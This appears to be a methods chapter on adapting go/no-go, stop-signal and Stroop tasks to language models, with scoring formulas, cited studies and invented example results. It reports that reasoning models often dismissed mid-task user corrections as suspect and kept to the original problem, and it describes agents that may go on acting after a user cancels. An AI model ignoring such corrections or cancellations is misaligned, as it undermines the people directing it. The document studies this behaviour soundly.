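The new letter should be an X in half of the tests and a go letter in the other half. More false alarms after the second history than after the first would show an effect of the proportion of go trials. The second and third histories have the same proportion, so more false alarms after the third would show an effect of the unbroken run. The 20 letters should differ from test to test, because repeating one sequence at temperature 0 adds almost no information.

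The fourth history, in which most trials are no-go, tests whether the model favors pressing in particular or repeats whichever response is more common. If it misses go letters after this history as often as it presses for X after mostly go trials, it has a habit of repeating the more common response. This is likely when both responses are printed words. With a tool, the two error rates could differ, because only pressing involves a call.

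The tester should also run the new letter with no history. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding past cases with their correct answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on 50 benchmarks from 53.5 to 41.9 percent. If a balanced history already causes many errors, the model may be having trouble with the format or length of the prompt.

Unrelated text earlier in the conversation can also affect the results. Yin gave a model a simulated door, a list of which keys worked, and an optional check that only repeated the list. The model ran the check first in 14 of 48 sessions with no earlier conversation, and in none of the 48 sessions that began with a user remarking that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledging it. Yin tested only one model and one family of prompts, but the result is a good reason to keep everything before the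 first trial identical across conditions.

### Scoring with d′ and the criterion

A false alarm can mean that the model failed to tell X from the other letters, or that it was inclined to press whatever it saw. Signal detection theory separates the two by assuming that each letter gives some amount of evidence for pressing, and that the model presses when the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence on go trials and on no-go trials, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means a bias towards pressing.

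Let H be the hit rate, the share of go trials on which the model presses, and F the false alarm rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so *CogBattery* adds 0.5 to each count of presses and 1 to each number of trials.

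Suppose a model makes 98 hits in 100 go trials and 20 false alarms in 100 no-go trials. The corrected rates are 98.5/101 = 0.975 and 20.5/101 = 0.203, and their z values are 1.964 and −0.831. So d′ = 1.964 + 0.831 = 2.795, and c = −0.5 × (1.964 − 0.831) = −0.57. The model distinguishes the letters well but is biased towards pressing.

The table adds some other invented results, each from 100 go and 100 no-go trials.

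| Result | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mostly go trials | 98 | 20 | 2.80 | −0.57 |
| After a balanced history | 92 | 8 | 2.76 | 0.00 |
| After mostly no-go trials | 80 | 2 | 2.80 | 0.57 |
| Always presses | 100 | 100 | 0.00 | −2.58 |
| Always withholds | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.58 |

If the first three rows came from one model, its trial history would have changed the false alarm rate tenfold with almost no effect on d′. A tester who reported only d′ would miss the habit that the go trials created. Ranking models by false alarms alone would put the one that always withholds at the top, although its responses don't distinguish the letters.

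Nama and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, without further training, stayed silent at every turn, so it never interrupted anyone but also never contributed when it should have.

Their training results also show why both measures are useful. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's rates of speaking when appropriate (counted as hits) and interrupting (counted as false alarms), along with the d′ and c calculated from them.

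| Llama-3.1-8B | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.2% | 73.1% | 0.52 | −0.88 |
| After training on examples | 47.9% | 4.4% | 1.65 | 0.88 |
| After further training with rewards | 81.4% | 22.7% | 1.64 | −0.07 |

Training on examples made the model much better at telling when to speak. Later training with rewards made it more likely to speak, but no better at telling when it should.

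The correction can distort d′ when no-go trials are rare. With 150 go trials and 50 no-go trials, a model that always withholds gets corrected rates of 0.5/151 and 0.5/51, which give a d′ of −0.38 instead of 0. A model that always presses gets 0.38. A tester using such a design should report these values alongside the results. Balanced accuracy, which Mo and colleagues use, avoids the problem by averaging the accuracy on go trials and on no-go trials, so any constant response scores 50 percent. However, it does not measure bias.

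### When a model makes no errors

Many models will make no errors on a simple version of the task. GPT-4o made none on the 50:50 version by Zhang, Qiu and Zhao. A perfect score shows that the model can identify the letters, apply the rule and use the response format, but it doesn't show how strong a habit the model can overcome.

The d′ measure also cannot rank models with perfect scores. With the correction, a perfect score gives a d′ of 5.16 on a test with 100 go and 100 no-go trials but only 3.96 with 20 of each, so the value mostly reflects the length of the test. Zero false alarms in 100 independent no-go trials is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

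Testers should make the test harder by strengthening the habit of giving the go response. Longer runs of go trials may do this, but using a response that models already tend to give, such as answering a question, is likely to work better. For example, the prompt could list easy sums and tell the model to answer each one unless an asterisk follows it. The model has had far more practice at answering "7 + 5 =" than at leaving it unanswered.

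Other changes produce errors that don't come from difficulty withholding a response. The no-go signal in the PhenX Toolkit protocol is a repeated letter, so in the sequence X, Y, X, Y, Y a person withholds only at the last Y. That requires remembering the previous letter. A rule about the letter three places back, or a list of twelve no-go letters, would add more to remember. It is safer to mark the no-go trial within the item and repeat the rule next to every item. People also make more false alarms when the no-go letter looks like the go letters, but d′ falls because the letters are harder to tell apart.

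Each harder version of the task should be tested after a balanced history as well as a mostly go one. If false alarms rise from 0 to 12 percent after both histories, the new items are harder to classify. If they rise to 2 percent after the balanced history and 12 percent after the mostly go one, the habit of pressing accounts for most of the increase. Even when a model makes no errors, log-probabilities may show that it gives PRESS a higher probability on no-go trials after a long run of go trials.

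### Refraining from unnecessary tool calls

Assistants that can search the web or run calculations often face a version of the go/no-go problem in ordinary use, because sometimes they shouldn't use these tools. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model chooses the right response, which, depending on the question, is to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that the available tools aren't enough to answer. A fourth option, answering directly, is always wrong because every question requires a tool.

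Some models from 2024 preferred a tool call even when the prompt offered no tools. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 67 percent of such questions. Training that included examples of not calling a tool helped, but one small model then called tools too rarely. Its rate of calling nonexistent tools fell from 16 to 4.3 percent, but its score on a standard test of correct tool calls also fell, from 57.9 to 51.7 percent. Part of its improvement came from making fewer calls overall, as with a model that always withholds.

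Ross and colleagues also criticise earlier tests for checking only whether a model called a tool. Qwen models often correctly refrained from calling one but then chose the wrong alternative. The later *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) asked six models questions that they could answer on their own, with and without a related but unnecessary tool. Adding the tool cut the share they answered from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8 percent of trials, so it would have looked well controlled on a test that counted only calls, but the share it answered fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent.

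Sun and colleagues supply better evidence that calling tools is a habit. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has easy tasks that most models can do unaided and hard ones that they almost never can. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls, but it also did so on hard tasks, where models needed them. For one small Qwen model, each call avoided lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

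Unnecessary tool calls can make answers worse. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four of the seven models tested made redundant calls and performed worse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that enabling tools lowered accuracy by 3.29 to 14.48 percent on questions that models could answer from their own knowledge.

It is less clear that these are failures of inhibition. A model may call a tool because it fails to withhold the call, or because it wrongly judges that it needs the tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* supports the second explanation, arguing that models fail to recognise what they know. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define need by whether the particular model can solve the problem unaided. By that definition, tool calls did not match need in 26.5 to 54.0 percent of arithmetic cases. They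 attribute part of this mismatch to models recognising whether a tool is needed but not acting accordingly.

Sun and colleagues argue for a similar gap. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity before it replied, whether the model would fail without a tool. Across six models, the classifier ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89 to 96 percent of the time. It also did well within each level of difficulty, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones. But a classifier can find information that the model does not use when deciding whether to call a tool, so the model may still misjudge whether it needs one.

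An explicit rule would largely remove the question of whether a search is needed. The tester could give the model a search tool and tell it to search before answering every question except those about rivers, which it must answer directly. If 80 percent of the questions require a search, this is a go/no-go test with a real action to withhold. The tester counts searches on river questions as false alarms and records wrong answers given without a search separately. Comparing the results with those from a version in which only half the questions require a search shows how much of the error comes from the habit of searching.

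Testers also need to rotate the order of the tools. In one of Yin's experiments, the model made a needless check in 9 of 12 sessions when the checking tool came first in the menu and in 1 of 12 when it came second. Without rotation, a tester could conclude that a model has a habit of acting when it only tends to pick the first item in the menu.

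## Stop-signal tests

A stop-signal test measures how well a subject can cancel a response that is already under way. In people, the main score is the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), which experimenters estimate with Logan and Cowan's 1984 race model. A tester has to understand the race model before adapting the task, because most language models don't fit its assumptions.

### The race model and SSRT

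On each stop trial, the go process starts when the arrow appears, the stop process starts when the stop signal appears, and the person presses the key if the go process finishes first. Suppose the signal comes 250 milliseconds after the arrow and stopping takes 230 milliseconds. The stop process then finishes 480 milliseconds after the arrow, and the person fails to stop whenever the go process takes less than that. If SSRT is treated as constant,

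P(respond on a stop trial) = F(delay + SSRT)

where F(t) is the share of ordinary go responses faster than t. Longer delays therefore cause more failures. The model also predicts that failed stops will be faster than the average go response, because the stop process cancels the slow ones. It works for any distribution of finishing times, as Logan and Irwin (2000) point out, and researchers have applied it to key presses, hand squeezes, eye movements and typewriting.

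Experimenters usually set the stop-signal delay with a staircase. They lengthen it by 50 milliseconds after a successful stop, which makes the next stop harder, and shorten it by 50 milliseconds after a failure. The delay settles at a level where people stop successfully half the time. The staircase also discourages people from waiting for the signal, because the delay grows if they slow down. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend at least 50 stop trials per person for comparing groups, and they warn that comparing individuals may take more.

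The recommended way to estimate stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) is the integration method. If a person completes 200 go trials and responds on 45 percent of stop trials, with an average stop-signal delay of 250 milliseconds, SSRT is the 90th fastest go reaction time (45 percent of 200) minus 250 milliseconds.

1. Sort the 200 go times from fastest to slowest.
2. Take 45 percent of 200, which is 90, and find the 90th fastest time. Here it is 480 milliseconds.
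3. Subtract the average delay. SSRT is 480 − 250 = 230 milliseconds.

The go process finished first on 45 percent of stop trials, so the stop process must have finished at about the time by which the fastest 45 percent of go responses had occurred. Each go trial without a response is assigned the slowest time in the list. An older shortcut subtracts the average delay from the average go time, but a few very slow presses can distort it. If slow presses raised this person's average go time to 540 milliseconds, the shortcut would give an SSRT of 290 milliseconds.

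Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating SSRT for anyone who responds on fewer than 25 percent or more than 75 percent of stop trials. They also advise against it when a person's responses on failed stop trials are slower on average than their go responses, since the race model predicts they will be faster.

### Evidence against independence

The calculation uses go times from trials without a stop signal to work out what happened on trials with one. This requires context independence, meaning the go process has the same distribution of finishing times whether or not a stop signal appears. The model also assumes stochastic independence, meaning the speed of the stop process on any one trial does not depend on the speed of the go process.

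In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested context independence on 860,568 trials from 675 people. They compared each failed stop with the go trial just before it, so that gradual changes in a person's speed would not affect the result. At delays under 200 milliseconds, failed stops were slower on average than go responses, although under the race model they should be faster, especially at short delays. The signal seems to have slowed some presses without preventing them.

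Short stop-signal delays are common. About half of the stop trials had delays of 200 milliseconds or less, and leaving out trials with delays below 200 milliseconds significantly lowered the estimated stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) in 24 of the 25 conditions. Short delays can also change a study's conclusions. In one dataset, people seemed to stop faster when 40 percent of trials had a stop signal than when 20 percent did, but only people whose delays were mostly short showed this difference.

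It is unclear how widespread the problem is. Only 6 of the 25 conditions showed a statistically significant violation on their own, although the combined data did. In *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, four checks found no violation, yet people still stopped faster when signals were frequent. Its go task was very simple, with arrows that matched the arrow keys. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* also raises the possibility that violations depend on task complexity. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* reports that in the ABCD study, a large American study of child development, 524 of 8,464 participants (6.2 percent) responded more slowly on failed stops than on go trials. That check detects only severe violations, so milder ones may be more common.

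Bissett and colleagues consider two kinds of explanation. Going and stopping may interfere with each other only when the two signals arrive close together, in which case researchers could exclude short delays. Alternatively, the stop process may sometimes be weak at any delay, so that it slows a press without cancelling it. Excluding short delays would then only hide the problem, and researchers would need a new model to estimate SSRT.

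### What else SSRT includes

Even if the race model holds, SSRT includes the time the eyes take to register the signal and the time the muscles take to act. In *Non-decision time*, Statham and colleagues (2026) estimated this visuomotor delay from seven earlier datasets and a new experiment with 37 people. They looked for when, after the stop signal, responses first became less frequent than on go trials. Earlier responses came too soon for the signal to affect them.

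In the new experiment's manual task, visuomotor delay averaged 192 milliseconds of a 266-millisecond SSRT and explained 40 percent of the differences between individuals. For eye movements, it averaged 60 of 174 milliseconds and explained 7 percent. A long SSRT on a button-pressing task may therefore partly reflect a long visuomotor delay. In one of the earlier datasets, SSRT was 29 milliseconds longer for dim signals than for bright ones, but subtracting visuomotor delay reduced the difference to 11 milliseconds.

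One reviewer objected that Logan and Cowan had already acknowledged these delays in 1984. Statham and colleagues replied that their new claim is about *differences* in SSRT between people or conditions, which later researchers have widely attributed to inhibition. Another reviewer criticised the study's figures of 80 and 85 percent shared variance between SSRT and visuomotor delay, because those figures pool hand and eye responses, which have very different delays. The 40 percent figure is a better guide to differences between people.

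Statham and colleagues propose replacing SSRT with the selective stopping delay. In their experiment, a second dot sometimes appeared shortly after the target. People had to withhold their response if the second dot differed in colour from the target, and otherwise ignore it. Both kinds of dot disrupted responses at first, then their effects diverged. The selective stopping delay is the time between the start of the disruption and that divergence. If the disruption began 190 milliseconds after the dot appeared and the effects diverged at 240, the delay would be 50 milliseconds.

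The selective stopping delay doesn't rely on the race model, and it is meant to be unaffected by how often a person stops. It also reversed one conclusion, because it was 71 milliseconds longer for eye movements than for button presses, whereas stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) was shorter. However, seven people had negative delays in the manual task, which is impossible and probably reflects noise. A reviewer pointed out that the study gave no reliability figures and that noise could also explain why the new measure didn't correlate with SSRT, so it isn't yet a proven replacement.

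People can also fail to start the stopping process at all, for instance because their attention lapses. Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), in *Reliability of triggering the stop process*, estimated that these trigger failures occurred on 10.5 percent of stop trials on average among 113 healthy adults. Individual estimates ranged from 2.5 to 45 percent, but these relied partly on the group's results because each person had only 32 stop trials. People with more trigger failures also tended to have longer SSRTs (r = 0.55).

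Ignoring trigger failures overestimates SSRT. If a person fails to trigger stopping on a share m of stop trials, and the go process wins on a share p of the rest, they respond on m + (1 − m) × p of all stop trials. In the worked example, the person responded on 45 percent of stop trials. If 10 percent of stop trials were trigger failures, p is (0.45 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.39, so the calculation should use roughly the 78th fastest go time instead of the 90th. If that time were 465 milliseconds, SSRT would be 215 milliseconds instead of 230.

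Verbruggen and colleagues suggest checking for trigger failures by adding trials on which the stop signal appears at the same time as the arrow. The go process has no head start on these trials, so a response suggests that the signal failed to trigger stopping.

### Why an ordinary prompt contains no race

When one prompt contains both the arrow and the XX, the model has no response under way to cancel, so the test is a go/no-go task. The model might still make more errors at longer stated delays, as people do, but it has probably been trained on descriptions of the task and could be reproducing the pattern from them. Sending the arrow and the XX in separate messages doesn't create a race between responding and stopping either, because the model will have finished answering the arrow before the XX arrives. The same problem affects the GPT-4o stop-signal simulation discussed in the next section.

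### Stopping an answer partway through

A tester who controls the software can interrupt a longer response by pausing the model between two tokens and adding a signal. The table outlines four proposed designs. Researchers have already interrupted reasoning models, but for other purposes.

| Proposed design | Stop-signal delay | Stopping curve: share of stop trials, at each delay, on which the model… | Message to ignore | Race assumptions that still apply |
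|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message inserted into an answer | Tokens written before the message | Continues the answer | A similar marker at the same point | Context independence only in a limited form |
| Answer begun for the model | Tokens supplied before the message | Continues the answer | A similar marker at the same point | Context independence only in a limited form |
| Reasoning interrupted | Share of the usual reasoning completed | Still gives the answer | A remark that doesn't affect the task | Context independence only in a limited form |
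| Speech model that listens while speaking | Milliseconds between the go word and the stop word | Still speaks | A similar word | Possibly both, but the tester must check |

To use an inserted message as the stop signal, the tester could ask the model to write the numbers from one to sixty in words, and to end its reply at once if the marker HALT appears. The software pauses the model after a chosen number of tokens, inserts HALT and lets the model resume. On other trials it inserts either nothing or NOTE, which the model has been told to ignore. If the model also stops after NOTE, it may be reacting to any interruption.

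An invented set of results shows how to interpret the scores.

| Tokens before the marker | Continues after HALT | Continues after NOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 98% |
| 20 | 8% | 98% |
| 100 | 24% | 97% |

When the stop signal comes at zero tokens, the model has written nothing, so the trial is a go/no-go test. The 5 percent failure rate here serves the same purpose as the failure rate on human trials where the arrow and stop signal appear together. At 100 tokens, the failure rate is 24 percent. If the 5 percent that fail at zero tokens would also fail at 100, the extra failures make up (0.24 − 0.05)/0.95, or 20 percent, of the remaining trials.

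Those extra failures may come from a habit of continuing the list, but they may also occur because the instruction is 100 tokens further away. To test for the effect of distance, the tester can put 100 tokens of unrelated text between the instruction and the start of the list, and insert HALT before the model writes anything. The model may also stop more easily when HALT follows a comma than when it follows "thirty-", where the model has a strong tendency to finish the number. Each delay should therefore include both positions.

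The tester can count the tokens the model writes after HALT instead of estimating an SSRT in tokens. A model that finishes the current number and then stops has done much better than one that carries on to sixty. The tester can also use a fixed set of delays instead of a staircase. A staircase settles at 50 percent only if failures become more common as the delay grows, which may not happen with a model. Fixed delays show the whole curve of failure rate against delay, even if it is flat.

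In the second design, the tester writes the start of the answer, including HALT, and has the model continue it, so every model starts from the same text. The tester should first run this text without HALT to check that the model usually continues the list, since otherwise there is no strong response to stop.

In a standard language model, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far. If the tester supplies exactly the tokens the model would have written, the model has the same tendency to continue as if it had written them itself. Once HALT is inserted, the probabilities for the next token already depend on it, so the model has no equivalent of a person's finger that is already moving when the stop signal arrives. Inserting HALT partway through an answer can therefore test whether the model overrides a strong tendency to continue, but it doesn't create a race between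 two processes.

Context independence applies only in a limited form. The text before the marker can be identical in every condition, but the marker may change what the model writes next. Comparing lists after NOTE with uninterrupted lists would show whether it does. Stochastic independence has no equivalent here, because going and stopping don't have separate finishing times.

### Interrupting reasoning models

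Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, ran experiments close to a stop-signal test. They gave mathematics and programming problems to several open models, including Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They recorded each model's full reasoning, cut it off at points between 10 and 90 percent of its length, and inserted an interruption. They measured progress in tokens, so server speed couldn't affect the results.

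In hard interruptions, the software closed the reasoning section and the model had to answer. Accuracy was usually higher when the interruption came later. On harder problems, early interruptions sometimes produced final answers up to ten times as long as usual, because the models kept reasoning in the answer. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the leaked reasoning often appeared in code comments.

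Leakage resembles a failed stop, since the model continues an activity that was supposed to end. But the basic version of this interruption closed the reasoning section without telling the model in words to stop reasoning, and the model still had an unfinished problem to solve. Continuing to reason may have been its best chance of getting the answer right. The behavior of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was closer to a failed stop. Even when the software forced it to begin with the answer, it often went on to write its reasoning afterward.

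In soft interruptions, the model received a request to answer faster. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less, while Magistral changed little. When the request came near the end of the reasoning, it sometimes made the output longer, because the model used extra tokens to discuss it. On harder problems, some models abandoned their reasoning almost immediately and gave wrong answers, which Wu and colleagues call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percent. A stop-signal test that measured only how quickly a model stopped reasoning would count panic as a success.

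The third kind of interruption corrected the problem, for example by changing the range of a score from 0 to y to 1 to y. Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent. Models often treated the correction as suspect and continued with the original problem, even though the system prompt had told them to expect updates. Wu and colleagues then added a short passage in the model's voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user. This worked on the two easier mathematics sets, but not on harder mathematics or programming.

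These doubts matter for a stop-signal test because a model that ignores a stop message it treats as fake hasn't necessarily failed to inhibit its response. The tester can check by inserting a request that doesn't oppose a strong habit, such as to put the final answer in brackets. If the model ignores that too, the problem may lie in how the tester inserts messages. The message's position can also matter, as corrections sent as a new user message worked slightly less well than corrections placed inside the reasoning with the added passage.

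Shorter reasoning doesn't remove these problems. Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, a method that keeps reasoning brief. When they interrupted the reasoning 30 percent of the way through, the final answers were 6.27 times as long as usual on programming problems and 1.38 times as long on competition mathematics. When they asked the model to hurry at the same point in the mathematics problems, panic occurred in 13.1 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for ordinary reasoning.

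None of these interruptions told the model to withhold its answer. A stop-signal version could insert the message "Cancel this request and reply only with 'cancelled'" at the same points. The stopping curve would show how often the model still gave the answer at each point. The message that the model should ignore could be "The user has resized the window."

A model has often found the answer by late in its reasoning, which may make the answer harder to withhold. The tester can check whether the model has the answer by forcing one at each cut, as in the hard interruptions. For example, the forced answer might be correct on 20 percent of problems after a tenth of the reasoning and on 85 percent after nine tenths. If the model fails to cancel mainly on problems where it already has the answer, then having the answer matters more than how long the model has been reasoning.

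Researchers can do this only with models whose reasoning they can access and edit. Wu and colleagues couldn't run their main tests on closed models, because the services that provide them don't allow it.

Interruptions also matter for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on web tasks in which the user adds to, revises or retracts a request partway through. A retraction comes closest to a stop signal, but the agent still has a task to finish. In a stricter version, the user would cancel an online order after the agent had made a set number of clicks, which would serve as the delay. The stopping curve would show how often the agent still placed the order at each delay. Some trials could instead include a message the agent should ignore, such as "I'm back at my desk."

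This version would have a definite act to prevent, like the key press in the human task. But if the agent receives the cancellation before it chooses its next click, there is still no race between responding and stopping.

### Models that listen while they speak

A race requires two processes that overlap in time, and a speech model that can listen while it speaks could have them. In a proposed test, a recorded voice says "left" or "right" and the model has to repeat the word as quickly as possible. On a quarter of trials, the voice then says "stop". The delay is the time in milliseconds between the starts of the two recorded words, and the stopping curve shows how often the model speaks anyway at each delay. On other trials, the second word is "step", which the model has to ignore.

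As with people, a successful stop would have no response time to measure, so a tester could use the staircase and the integration method. The tester would first need to compare the timing of failed stops with that of ordinary responses. If "stop" slows the model's reply without preventing it, context independence fails. Adding "step" could make this more likely. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (2015) reports that, in people, going and stopping depend strongly on each other when some signals call for stopping and others don't. A tester who wants an SSRT should therefore also run a version without "step".

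The measured time could also include delays outside the model. If the software has already queued 200 milliseconds of sound, the listener will hear it even if the model stops at once. The method of Statham and colleagues could help, by measuring when the model's speech first changes after either word and when its responses to "stop" and "step" begin to differ. Separate software, rather than the model, might also cut off the sound whenever it detects a voice. The tester could detect this from the "step" trials, because the sound would stop on those too.

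In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), one agent sends a message in segments, and another decides after each segment whether to interrupt. Listeners that relied on prompting alone tended to interrupt before they had enough information, which often led to more rounds of conversation or worse results. The experiment tests when the listener chooses to interrupt, not whether the sender can stop, because the sender always stops when it gets the signal.

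A tester could change this by letting the sender decide whether to continue. After a set number of segments, the listener would write either "Stop, I have what I need" or "Go on, I'm following". The delay would be the number of segments sent before the message, and the stopping curve would show how often the sender continued after being told to stop. The sender would have the message before starting its next segment, so this would still be a go/no-go decision, made partway through a longer response.

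## Measuring conflict without reaction times

People usually name the ink colour of a conflicting colour word correctly, but the conflict slows them down. A language model that answers "blue" when shown RED in blue ink may have come close to answering "red", but its reply doesn't show this and it has no natural reaction time. Researchers have therefore tried other measures, all of which are also affected by things other than conflict.

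| Substitute | What else changes it | Best control |
|---|---|---|
| Server response time | Hardware, network, other users' requests, length of the reply | None that makes it useful for one-word answers |
| Number of reasoning tokens | How wordy the model is, doubts about the answer format, recognising the test | Neutral items in the same format, with many samples of each |
| Probability of the cued answer | Other spellings, other ways to begin the reply | The same item without the instruction |
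| Log-odds between the cued and instructed answers | Frequency and length of the two words, a preference for one label | The same two answers in a neutral item |
| Perplexity of the whole reply | Wording of the reply, earlier replies in the same format | The same possible replies in every condition |
| Times the model writes down | What the model has read about the task, hints in the prompt | Asking for times without running the task |

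Server response time is the least useful measure of conflict. A standard model passes each token through the same number of layers, or processing steps, whether or not the prompt contains a conflict. Some services have a small model guess the next few tokens and a larger one check them. A surprising word can then take longer, but the delay depends on how well the small model guesses.

The number of reasoning tokens at least reflects something the model does. If a model writes 400 tokens before answering an incongruent item and 150 before answering a neutral one, it is handling the two differently. It may be resolving a conflict, or it may be explaining the Stroop task after recognising it. A low count is also ambiguous, because the item may have been easy or the model may have answered with the printed word straight away.

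### Probabilities and log-odds

The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can show conflict even when the model answers correctly. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of their flanker study, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded this probability as well as the reply. Models were nearly perfect on congruent rows of letters and right about 40 to 60 percent of the time on incongruent ones. Even when they answered an incongruent row correctly, they tended to give the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent rows.

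A drop in the correct answer's probability doesn't show which other tokens gained. Suppose the correct answer is A and the flankers cue L. On a congruent item with the same correct answer, A has a probability of 0.95 and L has 0.01. On the incongruent item, A drops to 0.70. The flankers are competing with the middle letter if L has risen to 0.26, but not if L is still at 0.01 and the model has become more likely to begin with "The answer is". The log-odds of A over L separate these cases, falling from 4.55 to 0.99 in the first but only to 4.25 in the second.

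Log-odds can favour one answer simply because its word is more common, so *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* kept the same two answers in its conflict and neutral prompts. Unless both answers are single tokens, researchers must also choose between summing the tokens' log-probabilities, which penalises longer answers, and averaging them. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect in 43 of 44 combinations of model and type of conflict. In the remaining combination, a Mistral model showed interference of 0.34 by summing and −0.59 by averaging.

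The same study also tested whether its interference score rises with the strength of the habit, as a measure of conflict should. It measured habit strength as each model's preference for the habitual answer in a prompt with no redefinition. Each extra unit of log-odds in favour of that answer predicted about 0.11 more interference, after adjusting for word frequency, model size and other differences. The evidence is weakest for words redefined as their opposites, the closest equivalent of a Stroop conflict, where the relation was not distinguishable from zero.

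Small differences can also be numerical noise. When Rana ran the same prompts in batches with different prompts, their next-token probabilities changed by a median of 0.003 but by as much as 0.18. Testers should repeat some items unchanged to measure this noise.

### GPT-4o as a simulated participant

Zhang and colleagues used two of the weaker substitutes for reaction times, which were times the model wrote itself and the perplexity of its whole reply. They compared GPT-4o with 1,970 Mandarin-speaking adults on five tasks, and with a second group of 39 adults who did three more tasks in a brain scanner. They used GPT-4o to simulate 120 participants for the first group and 39 for the second, running each simulated participant in one continuous conversation at temperature 0.

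Zhang, Qiu and Zhao give their full prompts in *Supporting Information for Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*. They first told GPT-4o, "You are a real participant in a cognitive psychology experiment" (translated from Chinese). For the Stroop and go/no-go tasks, they asked it to state which key it chose, add a "calculation time" in milliseconds, and simulate human responses, including hesitation and errors.

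| Task | Times or accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Incongruent trials 89 ms slower than congruent ones (52 ms in people) | Higher on incongruent trials |
| Go/no-go, half go trials | 100% correct on go and no-go trials | Higher on no-go trials |
| Stop-signal | Perfect accuracy | Higher on successful stops than on go trials |
| n-back | 100%, 93.2% and 82.1% correct at 0-, 1- and 2-back | Lower as the task got harder |
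| Number switching | Slower in blocks that mixed two rules, with no reliable extra cost when the rule changed | No reliable difference |
| Letter-number switching | No reliable cost when the rule changed | Higher when the rule changed |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o reproduces human interference control but not human response inhibition, because people made more errors on no-go trials than on go trials and GPT-4o made none. They suggest that GPT-4o's Stroop effect was larger than people's because a model doesn't tire or lose focus.

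#### What the self-written times measure

The 89-millisecond difference is between numbers that GPT-4o wrote in its replies. GPT-4o had no clock and could not observe how long its processing took. Its training data almost certainly included the finding that people are slower on incongruent Stroop trials. The prompt called the task the "Stroop Interference Task" and labelled each combination of character and colour as congruent, incongruent or neutral, so GPT-4o only had to match each item to its label and write a larger number for the incongruent ones.

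The number-switching results also fit this explanation. The prompt described some blocks as using one rule and others as mixing two, and GPT-4o's times were about 58 milliseconds longer in the mixed blocks. The prompt did not identify the trials within a mixed block where the rule changed, and GPT-4o's times were no longer on those trials than on the rest. People slowed down both in mixed blocks and on trials where the rule changed. The n-back results fit less well, because the prompts named each level of difficulty but GPT-4o's times did not rise reliably from one level to the next.

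An effect larger than the human one is also unsurprising if GPT-4o was describing the finding. The supplement's literature review cites a large replication project in which models simulating participants systematically exaggerated effect sizes.

A tester could check this by giving GPT-4o each Stroop item with the correct answer and asking only how long a participant would take. If the estimates also differ by about 89 milliseconds, GPT-4o can produce the effect without choosing between the word and the ink colour. Response times that a model writes itself may still be useful for studying what it knows about human behaviour.

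#### What the perplexity measures

Zhang and colleagues calculated perplexity from the average log-probability of the n tokens in a reply:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises as the tokens become less predictable. The researchers interpreted the higher perplexity on no-go trials as a sign of inhibitory conflict that did not affect GPT-4o's behaviour.

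GPT-4o wrote different sentences on go and no-go trials. In translation, the go reply was "I choose to press the J key" and the no-go reply was "I choose not to press any key". Suppose a model gives the word that carries the decision, "to" or "not", a probability of 98 percent in both cases. It gives "any" 80 percent, because "a" would also fit, and every other word 100 percent. Counting each word as one token, the perplexity is exp(0.020/7) = 1.003 for the go reply and exp(0.243/7) = 1.035 for the no-go reply. The no-go trials therefore look harder, although the model gave both decisions the same probability.

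Swapping the roles of X and Y halfway through balanced the letters, but the no-go sentence still appeared only on no-go trials. The stop-signal task has the same problem.

The Stroop result is better evidence, because GPT-4o used the same two sentences, one for each colour, equally often in all three conditions. The calculation time weakens this evidence, because the supplement defines the average as covering the entire sequence. That would include the digits of the time, which are probably among the least predictable tokens in the reply. If GPT-4o's invented times varied more on incongruent trials, perplexity would rise even if the choice of key was just as certain. This could also explain part of the correlation of 0.31 between GPT-4o's times and its perplexity.

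The n-back results are another reason to doubt perplexity as a measure. Perplexity fell as the task got harder, and in the 2-back task, simulated participants with higher accuracy had higher perplexity (correlation about 0.53). One possible explanation is that the levels always came in the same order. By the 2-back stage, the conversation already contained many replies in the same format, which makes the next one easier to predict.

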